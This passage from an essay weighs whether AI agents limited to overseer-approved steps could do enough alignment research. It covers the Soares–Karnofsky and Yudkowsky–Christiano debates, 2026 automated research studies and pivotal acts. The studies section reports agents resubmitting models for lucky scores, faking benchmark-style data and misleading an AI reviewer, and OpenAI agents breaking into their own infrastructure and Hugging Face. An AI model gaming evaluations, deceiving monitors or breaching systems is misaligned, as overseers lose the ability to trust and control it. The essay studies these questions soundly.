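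Karnofsky disputed both premises. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough for an AI to avoid egregiously awful actions, which is a much lower standard than sharing human values. He also thought alignment research might require narrower abilities than Soares imagined, so an AI that was "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective might still do excellent research. He suspected the second disagreement mattered more, because if he came to believe that research required deep reflection, he would be much less confident that an AI could do it and remain restrained.

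Soares was about 85% confident in his argument, and he said this confidence came from a game he plays in his head. He proposes a way that imitating Alice could go wrong, and an imaginary opponent names some training data that would have corrected it. Soares then looks for a subtler failure that would survive the correction. He wins if the opponent can respond only with exotic and unlikely data. He admitted that the game is hard to judge because the players make everything up, and he suspected that Karnofsky would find this explanation frustrating.

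Karnofsky said it was plausible that someone who had thought about the matter in far more detail could be about 70% confident in Soares's view. But he didn't trust that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed. He had also discussed related questions with machine learning researchers, including Christiano, who seemed to him to understand the intuition and reject it. He called this a huge judgement call. Still, he found the argument more reasonable than MIRI's earlier, more abstract ones, and the exchange led him to see it as a plausible way for alignment to be very hard even when the training looks harmless.

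They also discussed what evidence might change their minds. Karnofsky listed over a dozen pieces of alignment research he admired, including ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge. He said Soares should move towards his view if an AI became the main contributor to work as impressive as the 20th percentile of that list, while AI training still resembled current methods and AIs still seemed silly in important ways. The work would have to show that the AI could grapple with the problem, so a clever trick wouldn't count. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

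Soares agreed that a clear signal was possible but was less optimistic about getting one, since he thinks much of the alignment work other people admire is hopeless. This is a problem for the whole plan, because if leading researchers can't agree on which human work is good, they may not agree about an AI's work either.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a shorter version of the reply. They accept that AI might help people see what is happening inside a model, but point out that detecting a dangerous aim doesn't tell anyone how to remove it. They reject the more ambitious plan of having an AI solve alignment itself because they think any AI able to do so would already be too capable to trust. Leike and Carlsmith would deny that the work needs such a capable AI, since they think many systems of about human ability could do it together.

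### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic tested part of Leike's idea in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results with each other. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and each team could work for up to 48 hours.

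The agents tried to raise a score computed from three to five public benchmarks, which are standard tests of a behaviour. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so that agents couldn't do well by concentrating on one test. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

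The agents improved the score on all ten failures. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's news report *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. On all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, however, the results didn't generalise.

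For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, all of whom had published on at least one of the failures, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

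The comparison gives the agents several advantages. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest, and propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

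The agents mostly searched among known techniques. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach adapted from earlier work. For power-seeking, 95% used an established method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the results. The agents' work is useful, but it is the "number-go-up" research that Carlsmith considers easiest to automate, and it doesn't look much like the work on Karnofsky's list.

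The experiment closest to Christiano's step-by-step scheme used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a measure of good behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least on failures that people have already identified. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% score, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

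### Two papers that their judges rejected

Open-ended research went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data have changed. Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

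The reviewers rejected both papers. The one on personalities scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The agents handled all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. The reviewers considered the agents' initial hypotheses sensible, since these resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

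The agents failed when those hypotheses ran into trouble. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small, artificial tests, and never looked for a new one in the remaining 110 hours. It then argued that no successful method could exist. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

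Soares and Karnofsky had argued about this same ability to drop a failed approach and rethink the problem. The agents behaved much like the model in Soares's story that ambles around because it hasn't learned the right habits. They didn't grab resources or even use the ones they had. This supports Soares's claim that open-ended research needs such habits. It doesn't show that an AI that acquires them will also acquire dangerous aims, and Karnofsky can still hope to see one that does the research without those aims.

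Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI had written the work. They also disclose that several members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and found a more realistic dataset, but otherwise it failed in similar ways. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

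### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as AI that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research assignments, some of which would take an experienced person a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was judging by its own metrics. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

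According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Researchers also had to help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and the figure excludes tasks that failed or had unclear outcomes. This fits the definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but the system cannot yet be left alone with a day's work. The interventions could be a good sign for supervision, since people were evidently following the work closely enough to correct it. They also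 took up researchers' time, and OpenAI doesn't report how much.

The same document reports that in July, OpenAI discovered its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. This was part of the incident in which agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Agents that still needed help with a day's research could therefore already get past barriers their developers had set. This fits Soares's expectation that AIs learn to overcome obstacles before they learn restraint, although hacking tests reward overcoming obstacles far more directly than research does.

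### How much of this depended on approval

None of these systems is strictly an approval-bounded agent. Anthropic's agents came closest. Before an agent could run a method, it had to explain the method in a short paper, and an AI monitor had to approve the code under three rules, which banned benchmark data and help from stronger models. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code. Within those limits, the agents kept whatever raised the score. An approval-bounded researcher would choose a method because its overseer judged it promising, but these agents could keep a method nobody understood if it followed the rules and worked.

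Agents also sometimes tried to get around the approval step. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Apart from a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, none came near the top of its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation itself. The true rate may also be higher, since the audit could have missed some cheating.

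Kirgis and colleagues' agents had even more freedom. They had their own computer, full web access and no overseer to approve individual steps, and over the days they increasingly ignored instructions about page limits and exploration time. OpenAI's researchers direct and correct their agents much as managers do with staff, whereas an approval-bounded agent acts only on predicted approval. Developers have therefore shown that loosely supervised systems can speed up parts of AI research, but not that approval-bounded systems can.

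The systems also did better when people could check their work more easily. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks already existed for them. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had already worked on the question. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI agents to become good at running alignment experiments fairly soon. He counts designing benchmarks as harder, conceptual work because it requires deciding what researchers are aiming for, which Anthropic's agents did not have to do.

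A mistake in that conceptual work may be hard to notice even if the AI is honest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research can contain systematic errors that human judges miss, leaving developers with false confidence in an unsafe system. This weakens Leike's point that people must evaluate human proposals too, because a few human researchers make different mistakes and criticise one another, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

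Automated alignment research also has to keep up with automated capabilities research, as Leike recognised in 2022. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour. They expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make experiments on those failures slow. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. By late 2026, Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to the amended filing for its planned share sale, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193*.

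## Which tasks would have to be done

Safe research assistants help only if their research leads to something that ends the danger. Yudkowsky thinks it must lead to one decisive action, and his examples need science far beyond today's. Christiano and others have less ambitious tasks in mind. How useful the agents must be depends on which tasks are necessary.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital first defined a pivotal event as one that makes a large difference a billion years later. That definition included both rescues and disasters, such as an unaligned AI taking over the universe. Asking for the easiest pivotal event was therefore confusing, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky agreed to a narrower definition, and a pivotal act now means a good action that decisively secures humanity's future or makes success far more likely.

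Arbital's examples include making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive, copying human minds into fast computers, and preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, doesn't count because someone could still build a deadly AI afterwards. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technology is a borderline case.

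The definition leaves open how long the protection has to last. A reader suggested to Yudkowsky that launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory would be pivotal, and that nobody needs an AI to think of it. Yudkowsky replied that a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build dangerous AI on old computers. The reader answered that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. Yudkowsky wants a halt that lasts until people choose to lift it, which is much harder to achieve than a delay.

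His standard of safety, though, is low. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His objection to approval-bounded agents therefore doesn't depend on requiring perfect safety.

### Nanotechnology that stops other projects

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. An AI would design microscopic machines that spread through the open air, find the chips and melt them. He doesn't propose to do this. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. He says he can see an easier one but didn't describe it in those exchanges, so others can't check how much capability it requires.

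In September 2021 an anonymous researcher proposed to Yudkowsky what amounts to an approval-bounded agent. People would give the AI well-specified problems, endorse only actions they understood, and reject anything weird even if it seemed to work. Yudkowsky answered that nothing such an AI could do would be powerful enough to save the world. An AI that built mature nanotechnology would be powerful enough, he argued, but people can't reliably judge what a DNA sequence will do once a laboratory has turned it into proteins and the proteins have started building things, so something other than human inspection would have to make that AI safe.

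The researcher then suggested reaching nanotechnology "the hard way", as engineers would without AI, and using AI to speed up each step that people know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that someone would end the world with stolen code while the method was still 50 years of ordinary research from success, though he didn't say it was impossible. Doing 50 years of work in the two years he usually allows would mean doing everything 25 times as fast, including the checking. He didn't explain how he arrived at 50 years, but his reply shows that his objection is partly about time, since an overseer who can eventually understand every step may still understand it too late.

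Another problem is that an AI can't practise burning all GPUs by failing at it repeatedly, as it can learn Go by losing millions of games. It therefore has to use its skills, and behave well, in a situation unlike any it trained on. An overseer who has only rated its actions in ordinary situations has little experience of what to approve in this one.

Even with a perfectly aligned AI, someone would have to authorise the pivotal act, and Yudkowsky admits that he can't see how any current AI company or government would come to do so. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than anyone aligning the AI, but other participants doubted that the major powers would let Singapore keep it.

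### A strawberry and a brain

Yudkowsky's strawberry task separates the technical problem from the political one. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate and then stop without causing any other large effects. The strawberries must be identical down to the level of cells, but not necessarily of molecules. The second strawberry has no practical use, but the task stands in for a pivotal act because it seems to need biotechnology of comparable difficulty and requires the AI to do one thing and nothing more.

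An overseer could compare the finished strawberries under a microscope, but she would have much more trouble judging the machinery that made them, which might also do other things, such as leave the building. This is the X-and-only-X problem again, which is why Yudkowsky thinks approving the result isn't enough. An approval-bounded agent could still help biologists work towards the strawberry by steps they understand, so this task also leaves open how long the world can wait. The strawberry task bears on the usefulness threshold only if the tasks that are needed resemble it.

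Emulating a human brain on a computer may be a better candidate. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, suggests using AI to build accurate, fast-running emulations of people and then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. The copies could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene in a particular one before it became dangerous, without destroying property on a huge scale. The commenter also hopes that AI would be easier to align for this task than for melting GPUs.

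The emulation project needs a way to scan a brain in fine detail, a good model of how its cells behave, and enough computing power. Arbital warned that a complete scan might reveal how the brain's learning works, and that others could then quickly build an unaligned AI on the same principles. But researchers can test emulation in stages. They could train a mouse in a maze, emulate its brain, and see whether the emulation remembers the route. An overseer can understand that test even if she can't follow every detail of the model. This makes emulation a better fit for approval than machines released into the air.

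Yudkowsky's case that a limited AI couldn't do the science depends on his view of what science is. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's later conversation about scientific reasoning, he argued that universities produce many papers that rearrange familiar sentences and contribute little to progress. He thought the real skill passes from a few good scientists to their students. A language model might learn to debate economics with a professor by paraphrasing arguments from the internet, but still be unable to make a good argument that no economist had made before.

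Ngo replied that he expected AI to do science better than people at the 10th percentile of intelligence before it became fully general. He argued that those people have the same kind of brain as Einstein, so it would be surprising if narrow AI's abilities stopped in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without general intelligence would stop below the 10th percentile. He admitted that the range of human ability had proved a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's distrust of peer review made his view hard to test, because an AI that got papers published wouldn't refute it.

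### A treaty, or ten years of work by 1,000 people

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes two quite different tasks, helping two racing countries agree on a treaty and matching ten years of work by 1,000 competent people. Drafting a treaty doesn't obviously require any action that an informed diplomat couldn't judge.

Yudkowsky's doubts about such a treaty concern governments more than AI. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo predicted that governments and wider society would put about as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. Yudkowsky commented that an AI ban would take effort on the scale of a world war, including credible threats of military action against former allies. He said countries had banned chemical weapons partly because nobody made much money from them and everybody found them horrible. He thought banning AI would be more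 like banning advanced metal-forging so that no one could overtake the United States and China in building aircraft.

Carl Shulman agreed that the ban would be much harder than the one on chemical weapons, and added that the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after promising not to. But he noted that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines each contain more than 100,000 parts. He guessed that if the chain disappeared, the world would not rebuild it within two years but would within ten. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and became somewhat less pessimistic about controlling chips, though he expected other countries to start copying the supply chain.

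This exchange suggests that the treaty depends less on intelligence than it first seemed to. Better advice doesn't make a government willing to enforce an agreement against its allies. An AI might help by persuading officials, but approval is a poor safeguard for that work, because successful persuasion produces approval whether or not the argument was honest. Approval seems better suited to technical work, such as designing inspections that both countries can examine.

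Yudkowsky argues that if a pivotal act didn't need an AI much more capable than people, people could do it now, and they evidently can't. This argument works against tasks that need only a bright idea, but it is weaker against tasks that need a lot of competent labour, because nobody has organised an effort as large as 1,000 people working for ten years. If a job needs W person-years of work and rivals leave T years to do it, it needs W/T workers. The 10,000 person-years that 1,000 people supply in ten years would take 5,000 workers over two years, or 20,000 over six months. Running more copies of an AI can supply these workers if the job divides into pieces that each copy can manage.

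### One decisive act or many contributions

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano rejected the search for a single decisive act. He argued that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger from unaligned AI by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. On this view, an approval-bounded agent is useful as soon as it does some of this work better than people, so the usefulness threshold is low.

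When another reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 list recommended deploying AI gradually, with slightly higher stakes each time, Yudkowsky asked what the AI would do before a careless competitor destroyed the world six months later. The reader suggested safety research, regulators and monitoring systems. Yudkowsky's general answer to such proposals is that adding to a large pool of helpful work doesn't end the danger, because somebody still has to prevent the next project from building a deadly AI, and the one after that.

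How much the contributions matter depends on the annual risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 20%, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten years. If many small contributions, none of them pivotal, reduce the risk to 5%, the chance rises to 60%, and at 1% it is 90%. But even at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is only 37%, so the contributions must eventually bring the risk close to zero. If catastrophe is almost certain each year once several careless groups have the technology, as Yudkowsky thinks, halving the risk delays catastrophe only briefly. Christiano expects a period in which useful AI exists and the annual risk is still moderate, and the value of gradual work depends on whether such a period occurs.

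A critic of the term "pivotal act" compared the problem to making a nuclear power plant safe, which engineers do with many layers of defence and seldom with one heroic intervention. A defender replied that AI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from here to a good future. Another participant, who was unsure about the term, thought it forced people to ask whether their vague plans would together end the period of danger. It is fair to ask this of Christiano's list, though a plan can end the danger without any single act that does so alone.

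In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop all the others by itself. He concludes that no single institution should try to stop them alone. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to act first, and it would have to employ people willing to violate property rights and national borders. He proposes that many states and companies each bring about part of the same change, which he calls a pivotal process.

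Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. One group might design the devices and others install them in different countries. Critch claims that dividing the work this way is safer and more practical than having one institution do everything, but he doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

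Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Other commenters asked what the system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake. One argued that any system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI could probably be hacked by one.

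The pieces of Critch's plan differ greatly in how well an overseer could judge an approval-bounded agent's work on them. People can test whether an AI has repaired a fault in a program, and they can sometimes prove it. Nobody yet knows how to recognise a rogue AI reliably, so an overseer would struggle to judge whether a detector for one worked. Dividing the plan among institutions reduces the risk that any one of them seizes control, but it doesn't make the hardest piece easier.

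### What a slowdown would change

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that a few major governments couldn't prevent a catastrophe unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. MIRI now asks governments to prevent one by agreeing to an international halt. Its researchers haven't concluded that weak AI can prevent one. If the halt worked, no AI would have to perform a pivotal act, and premise 2 of the objection would be false for as long as the halt held.

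A slowdown short of a halt would help too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. If companies acted on this and the time available grew from six months to two years, the 10,000 years of work would need 5,000 workers instead of 20,000. People would also have longer to check each step, which matters at least as much for an agent that depends on their approval.

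So far this is mostly a call for action. The Associated Press (2026) reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and that the accord he signed with six technology companies at the end of September commits them to police themselves. The voluntary accord covers internal controls and outside auditors.

### How far the systems of 2026 have come

AI has improved fastest at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of hard problems assembled by the research institute Epoch AI. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), the best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but those changes can't explain such a large increase.

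In October OpenAI went beyond problems with known answers, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If most of the manuscripts are correct, a model has produced many arguments that no mathematician had made, which is more than Yudkowsky expected of systems like GPT-3.

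It is still consistent with his view of pivotal acts. In his comments on Ngo's document, he said that he was comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world, but not with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called these different orders of problem and thought it was no coincidence that only the second could lead to a pivotal act. Approval is also easiest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, while an overseer has no such program for checking a treaty or a nanomachine.

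The evidence from laboratory science is thinner. Reuters (2026) reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*New York Times*, 2026). The work may show that AI can speed up a project that specialists already understand well, but it doesn't show that AI can take an unfamiliar problem from the first idea to a working experiment. The two AI research papers that human judges rejected in the summer suggest that this is still hard.

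Neither the mathematics nor the enzyme work tests whether an AI can be useful while taking only approved steps. FrontierMath gives credit for a correct answer however the model found it, and Lean accepts a valid proof even if no person can follow it. A closer test would be for an AI to design a molecular machine that works when a laboratory builds it, taking only steps its overseers had understood and endorsed.

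## Whether hard problems can be split among many limited agents

Five thousand AI workers can do 10,000 person-years of work in two years only if the work divides into pieces that each of them can do. Christiano's scheme is more demanding because, in every round, a team of weak agents has to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. If some kinds of thinking can't be divided, the team stops improving when it reaches them, and so does every agent that learns from the team, even if all the agents are safe.

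Some problems can clearly be split. Christiano gives an example in *Capability amplification* (2016, republished 2019). A weak question-answering system can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how chemists measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system had both facts but couldn't combine them. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether splitting works when the missing step is an idea that nobody on the team has.

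### The Hessian-free challenge

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that a system like Christiano's couldn't pass. Yudkowsky answered in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* by describing a team of smart workers who each live for one day. Each starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

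Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors fastest, which becomes very slow when the errors form a long, narrow valley. Hessian-free optimisation also uses the valley's curvature to decide how far to move in each direction. It does this without writing out the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

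Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, made the method work on deep networks. It relies on the fact that the slope at two nearby points shows how the curvature acts along the line between them:

Hd ≈ (∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

Here θ is the list of weights, f is the network's error, ∇f is its slope, H is the Hessian, d is a direction and ε is a small number.

Yudkowsky chose the Hessian-free method as his example because it has no everyday comparison. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the Hessian-free method in an engineering design. He thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent a metaphor that did. He admitted that the example was slightly dated, since nobody used the method any more.

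Yudkowsky also ruled out one answer in advance. People with pencils and paper can run any computer program by following simple rules for reading and writing symbols. A large enough team could therefore run an advanced AI by hand, and the AI could invent the algorithm. He compared a worker on such a team to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. There is no limit to what the team could work out, but its members' good judgement would have no influence on the result, which defeats the purpose of using people. So the challenge is to divide the work in a way that lets the workers still understand what they are doing.

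Christiano had already posed a harder version of the problem in *Capability amplification*, where he asks how people who have never encountered calculus, and who each work for one day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. It may be impossible to teach any of them the theory in a day, in which case they would have to divide the understanding among themselves and still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He thought this sounded hard, and he expected capability amplification to be less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

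### What people can write down, they can share out

In an earlier discussion, Yudkowsky had given calculus as an example of the kind of understanding that short-lived workers couldn't share. Christiano replied that workers can share anything people can formalise, because they can easily pass formal statements to one another. In his view, intuition lets a person quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time to reach formally, and a huge team has plenty of time.

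A worker who knows only arithmetic can evaluate the formula above by subtracting one list of numbers from another and dividing by ε, and a second worker can check the result. A large team could carry out the whole training method this way. But somebody first has to see that curvature is useful and that this fraction supplies it. Formalising the method doesn't explain how limited workers would come up with it.

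The history of the method gives both men some support. According to Martens, optimisation researchers had studied it for decades, and he also drew on procedures that others had published in 1994 and 2002. The method was therefore the work of many people, and probably none of them could have done all of it. But all of them knew calculus. The standard version failed on neural networks, and Martens had to make several changes that affected one another. For instance, he estimated curvature from a sample of the data but kept the same sample throughout each inner calculation, because that calculation breaks down if the curvature changes while it is running. To make a choice like this, one person has to consider the sampling and the inner calculation together.

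Christiano thinks that even this kind of understanding can be divided. One worker could represent one constraint that a theory puts on the world, another could represent a second, and a third could reason about whatever satisfies both. In the system his 2016 essay describes, a message can contain a pointer to another worker or to a place in a large shared memory, so a short message can refer to an enormous amount of material. A worker follows only the pointers she needs.

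### A week each, or ten minutes each

Zhu pressed Christiano on this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He supposed that working out how to upload a human mind and run it at 10,000 times normal speed would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning. Christiano asked whether Zhu really believed that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, couldn't do what one scientist does in a year. Zhu said he would be surprised if they couldn't, but he was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each.

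With a 40-hour week and a 50-week year, the first team supplies 2,000 person-years of thought and the second about 83 million. Zhu had more confidence in the first team, even though it does about 42,000 times less work. At the same ratio, he thought that ten million scientists working ten minutes each (about 830 person-years) couldn't match one scientist working for a week unless they became human transistors.

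His reason was the time it takes to catch up. Suppose each worker lasts L hours and needs h hours to learn what the others have found. The share of her time left for new work is

1 − h/L.

Zhu guessed that catching up might take a day or two, which leaves someone with a five-day week 60% to 80% of her time for new work. A worker with only ten minutes never finishes catching up, so even a trillion such workers contribute nothing. Another commenter feared that a week might also be too short for the most interesting scientific problems, because each scientist might spend the whole week digesting everything done so far.

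Christiano in effect answers that h need not grow with the problem, because no worker has to catch up on all of it. The commenter objected that lines of work often inform one another. A program exploring possible moves in a game might learn from one branch what to look for in another, but workers who report only to the person above them can't pass such lessons to one another. Christiano replied that a worker can have the other branch worked out again as part of her own task. This wastes a great deal of labour, but he doesn't expect the team to be efficient, because only the model trained on its work has to compete with rivals.

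Both men may be right about different stages of research. A student can learn in a few months the calculus that mathematicians took generations to develop, because textbooks divide it into small steps. No textbook exists at the frontier, so a newcomer has to make sense of half-formed ideas from other people's notes. Yudkowsky's challenge concerns invention, where h is probably large.

Christiano also discussed sudden creative insight, which people can't easily break into steps. He would replace it with a search, in which the team generates many possible ideas and checks each one. If finding an idea amounts to making 20 yes-or-no choices correctly, the team has about a million candidates to check, and with 40 choices it has about a trillion. Search can therefore replace insight only when the team can narrow the field first and check the results reliably. The checkers must also avoid being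 fooled by bad candidates that happen to look good, which is a safety problem.

### Skills that exist only in a trained brain

Wei Dai, who has commented extensively on Christiano's proposals, suggested another obstacle, that splitting up a task can prevent agents from using some of their skills. For example, a bilingual woman who has seen a vast number of English phrases alongside their French translations may translate well without being able to state the rules she uses. An overseer can then draw on her skill only by giving her a whole sentence. If the overseer gives one word to each of 20 copies of her, none of them can use that skill.

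In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes splitting the task anyway, even though the translations get worse because no translator sees the full sentence. After enough rounds of splitting, the team might know no French at all and might only be able to recommend a dictionary. He accepts this because smaller questions give an attacker less room to manipulate the person answering them. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, someone who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

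Christiano then asks whether enough copies of this overseer, working together, could become arbitrarily smart. If so, they could relearn French from French texts, and the loss would be temporary. They would need a good method for learning from the world, but wouldn't need to start with the skill. He presents this as an open question, and the rest of his reply depends on the answer.

*Capability amplification* contains a mathematical version of Dai's point. In it, a person's brain holds a random function f, which turns any string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. She takes in one digit per second, and each session of work lasts N seconds. The team can find f for any string of up to N digits, but never for a string of N + 1. Further rounds don't help, because every round uses the same brain under the same time limit. Christiano calls this kind of barrier an obstruction. It divides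 possible agents into two groups, and no amount of amplification can make an agent in the lower group as good as those in the upper group.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is noise, the team loses nothing. If it holds details of human values, Christiano thinks an agent could do without them for a while, since it could still avoid disasters, keep people in control and learn the details later. But if f contains knowledge of how to make accurate predictions, he says "we may actually be in trouble", because an agent with this knowledge may outcompete one without it.

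This last case seems realistic. An experienced experimenter often senses that a result is wrong before she can say why, and she may have needed 20 years to develop that sense. Zhu reports that Christiano expected some tasks to end in a rule of thumb that one thing usually leads to another, which can't be broken down further.

### Two billion years of thought

These replies rest on Christiano's belief that people are universal reasoners, meaning they can think their way to any conclusion if they have enough time. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees aren't universal but most people above some level of intelligence are.

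In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu defends this belief using Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers that went unproved for more than 350 years. His argument has four premises.

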